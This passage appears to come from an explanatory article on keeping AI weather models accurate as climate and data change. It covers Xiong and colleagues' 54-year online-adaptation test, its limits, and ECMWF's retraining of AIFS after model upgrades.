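For Z500, the full method reduced the typical height error from about 3.8 metres to 2.5. The running correction alone achieved 95% of the reduction in squared error. It also beat the delta-Adapter on Z500, 2-metre temperature and pressure, although Xiong and colleagues did not include it in their six baselines. So most of the gain on the fields that improved most comes from the kind of method that NCEP adopted in 2006.

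The running correction increased the error for all four wind fields that Xiong and colleagues list. The gate therefore stays below 0.5 for wind, while for 2-metre temperature it gradually approaches 1. The flow-dependent part mattered most in individual storms. During Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, it reduced the Z500 error by 66%, and the map added little or nothing.

Using 128 random directions instead of the sensitive ones raised the average error by only about 2%. This average combines fields measured in different units, so it mostly reflects errors in geopotential (the quantity behind Z500) and pressure, which are numerically the largest.

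The frozen model's squared error for 2-metre temperature rose from about 0.30 K² in the first years to 0.37 K² in the last, while the adapted model's error stayed near 0.25 K². The frozen model's error was larger in years whose temperatures differed more from those of 1959 to 1968 (correlation 0.84). The correlation was 0.87 for Z500, 0.40 to 0.58 for winds, and only 0.06 for sea-level pressure.

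Climate change is not the only possible cause. The observations used to produce ERA5 also changed greatly over these decades, especially with the arrival of satellites. The adapted model was already better by about 0.05 K² in the first years, when the climate had hardly changed. By the end the advantage was 0.12 K², so roughly two fifths of it may have come from correcting errors the model had from the start.

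### What the 54-year test leaves open

Xiong and colleagues trained their frozen model on much less data than a forecasting centre would use, and by 2022 that data was more than fifty years old. ECMWF's current ensemble model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. A recently trained model has less drift to correct, so its gain for 2-metre temperature would probably be closer to the early figure of about 17% than the later 32%. Even 17% may be too high, because a model with more training data should start with smaller biases.

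The experiment used only one network. It gave each baseline the best settings from that baseline's own paper, although methods such as ELF were designed for ordinary time series. ELF left the Z500 error unchanged, which may be due to poor tuning as much as to a poor method. Xiong and colleagues report how their own settings performed on the evaluation years. If they used those results to choose the settings, their method had an advantage.

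The experiment did not compare adaptation with regular retraining, the obvious alternative, so it does not show which would forecast better, or whether adaptation still helps a model retrained every few years. Training the model on ten years of data took 576 GPU-hours, while running and adapting it over 54 years took 57. Most of those 57 were spent on forecasting, since even the baseline that used the least compute took 56. Retraining once a decade would have taken at least 2,880 GPU-hours over the period, but the retrained models would also have learned from several times as much weather data.

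The test also treated ERA5 as immediately available. ECMWF releases a preliminary version five days late and the final one after two to three months. With two forecasts a day, a live corrector using the preliminary data would issue about ten more forecasts before it could learn from the first. A forecasting centre could train the corrector on its own analyses, which arrive much sooner, but these change whenever the centre upgrades its weather model.

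### How forecasting centres keep AI models current

Such upgrades have already disrupted ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which went into operation in February 2025. AIFS starts its forecasts from the analyses of ECMWF's physical model. When an upgrade of the physical model changed the soil moisture in those analyses, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF (2026) named "rain pox".

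ECMWF handles these changes by retraining. It first trains its ensemble version of AIFS on ERA5 for 300,000 steps, then fine-tunes it on operational analyses from 2018 to 2024 for another 7,900. In May 2026 it upgraded the physical model again, with stronger links between ocean and atmosphere and a new treatment of sea ice. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new analyses raised the old AIFS's errors in 2-metre temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF therefore released a new AIFS on the same day as the new physical model.

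The centre had only five months of trial analyses from the new system for adapting the AIFS. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using them. With a separate last round of training on the trial data alone, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new conditions, depending on the learning rate. Mixing the trial data with older operational analyses worked better.

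In parts of the Arctic, 2-metre temperature errors measured against the analyses were still 30% higher than with the old pair of models, though the increase was less evident against observations. The trial data covered little of the winter, when snow on sea ice matters most, and the centre plans to train the next version on more winter data.

An upgrade of this kind causes a sudden shift on a known date, whereas Xiong and colleagues tested a gradual one. Their map could still be useful after an upgrade because it corrects fixed regional biases. With a 7-day half-life, it would correct half of a constant offset in a week and 95% in a month, without needing trial data. But it would do little at first, and the sudden jump in errors could cause a bad gradient step on A. A test across a real upgrade would show whether the map helps and whether the gradient step does harm.

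ERA6 will also replace ERA5. It uses a newer physical model and includes the ocean, and ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6 data, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. Developers who switch to it will have to retrain their models or correct for the difference. ECMWF is also testing a model that forecasts directly from observations, without any analysis. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), this model has to handle gaps, delays and changes in the observing network as they happen.
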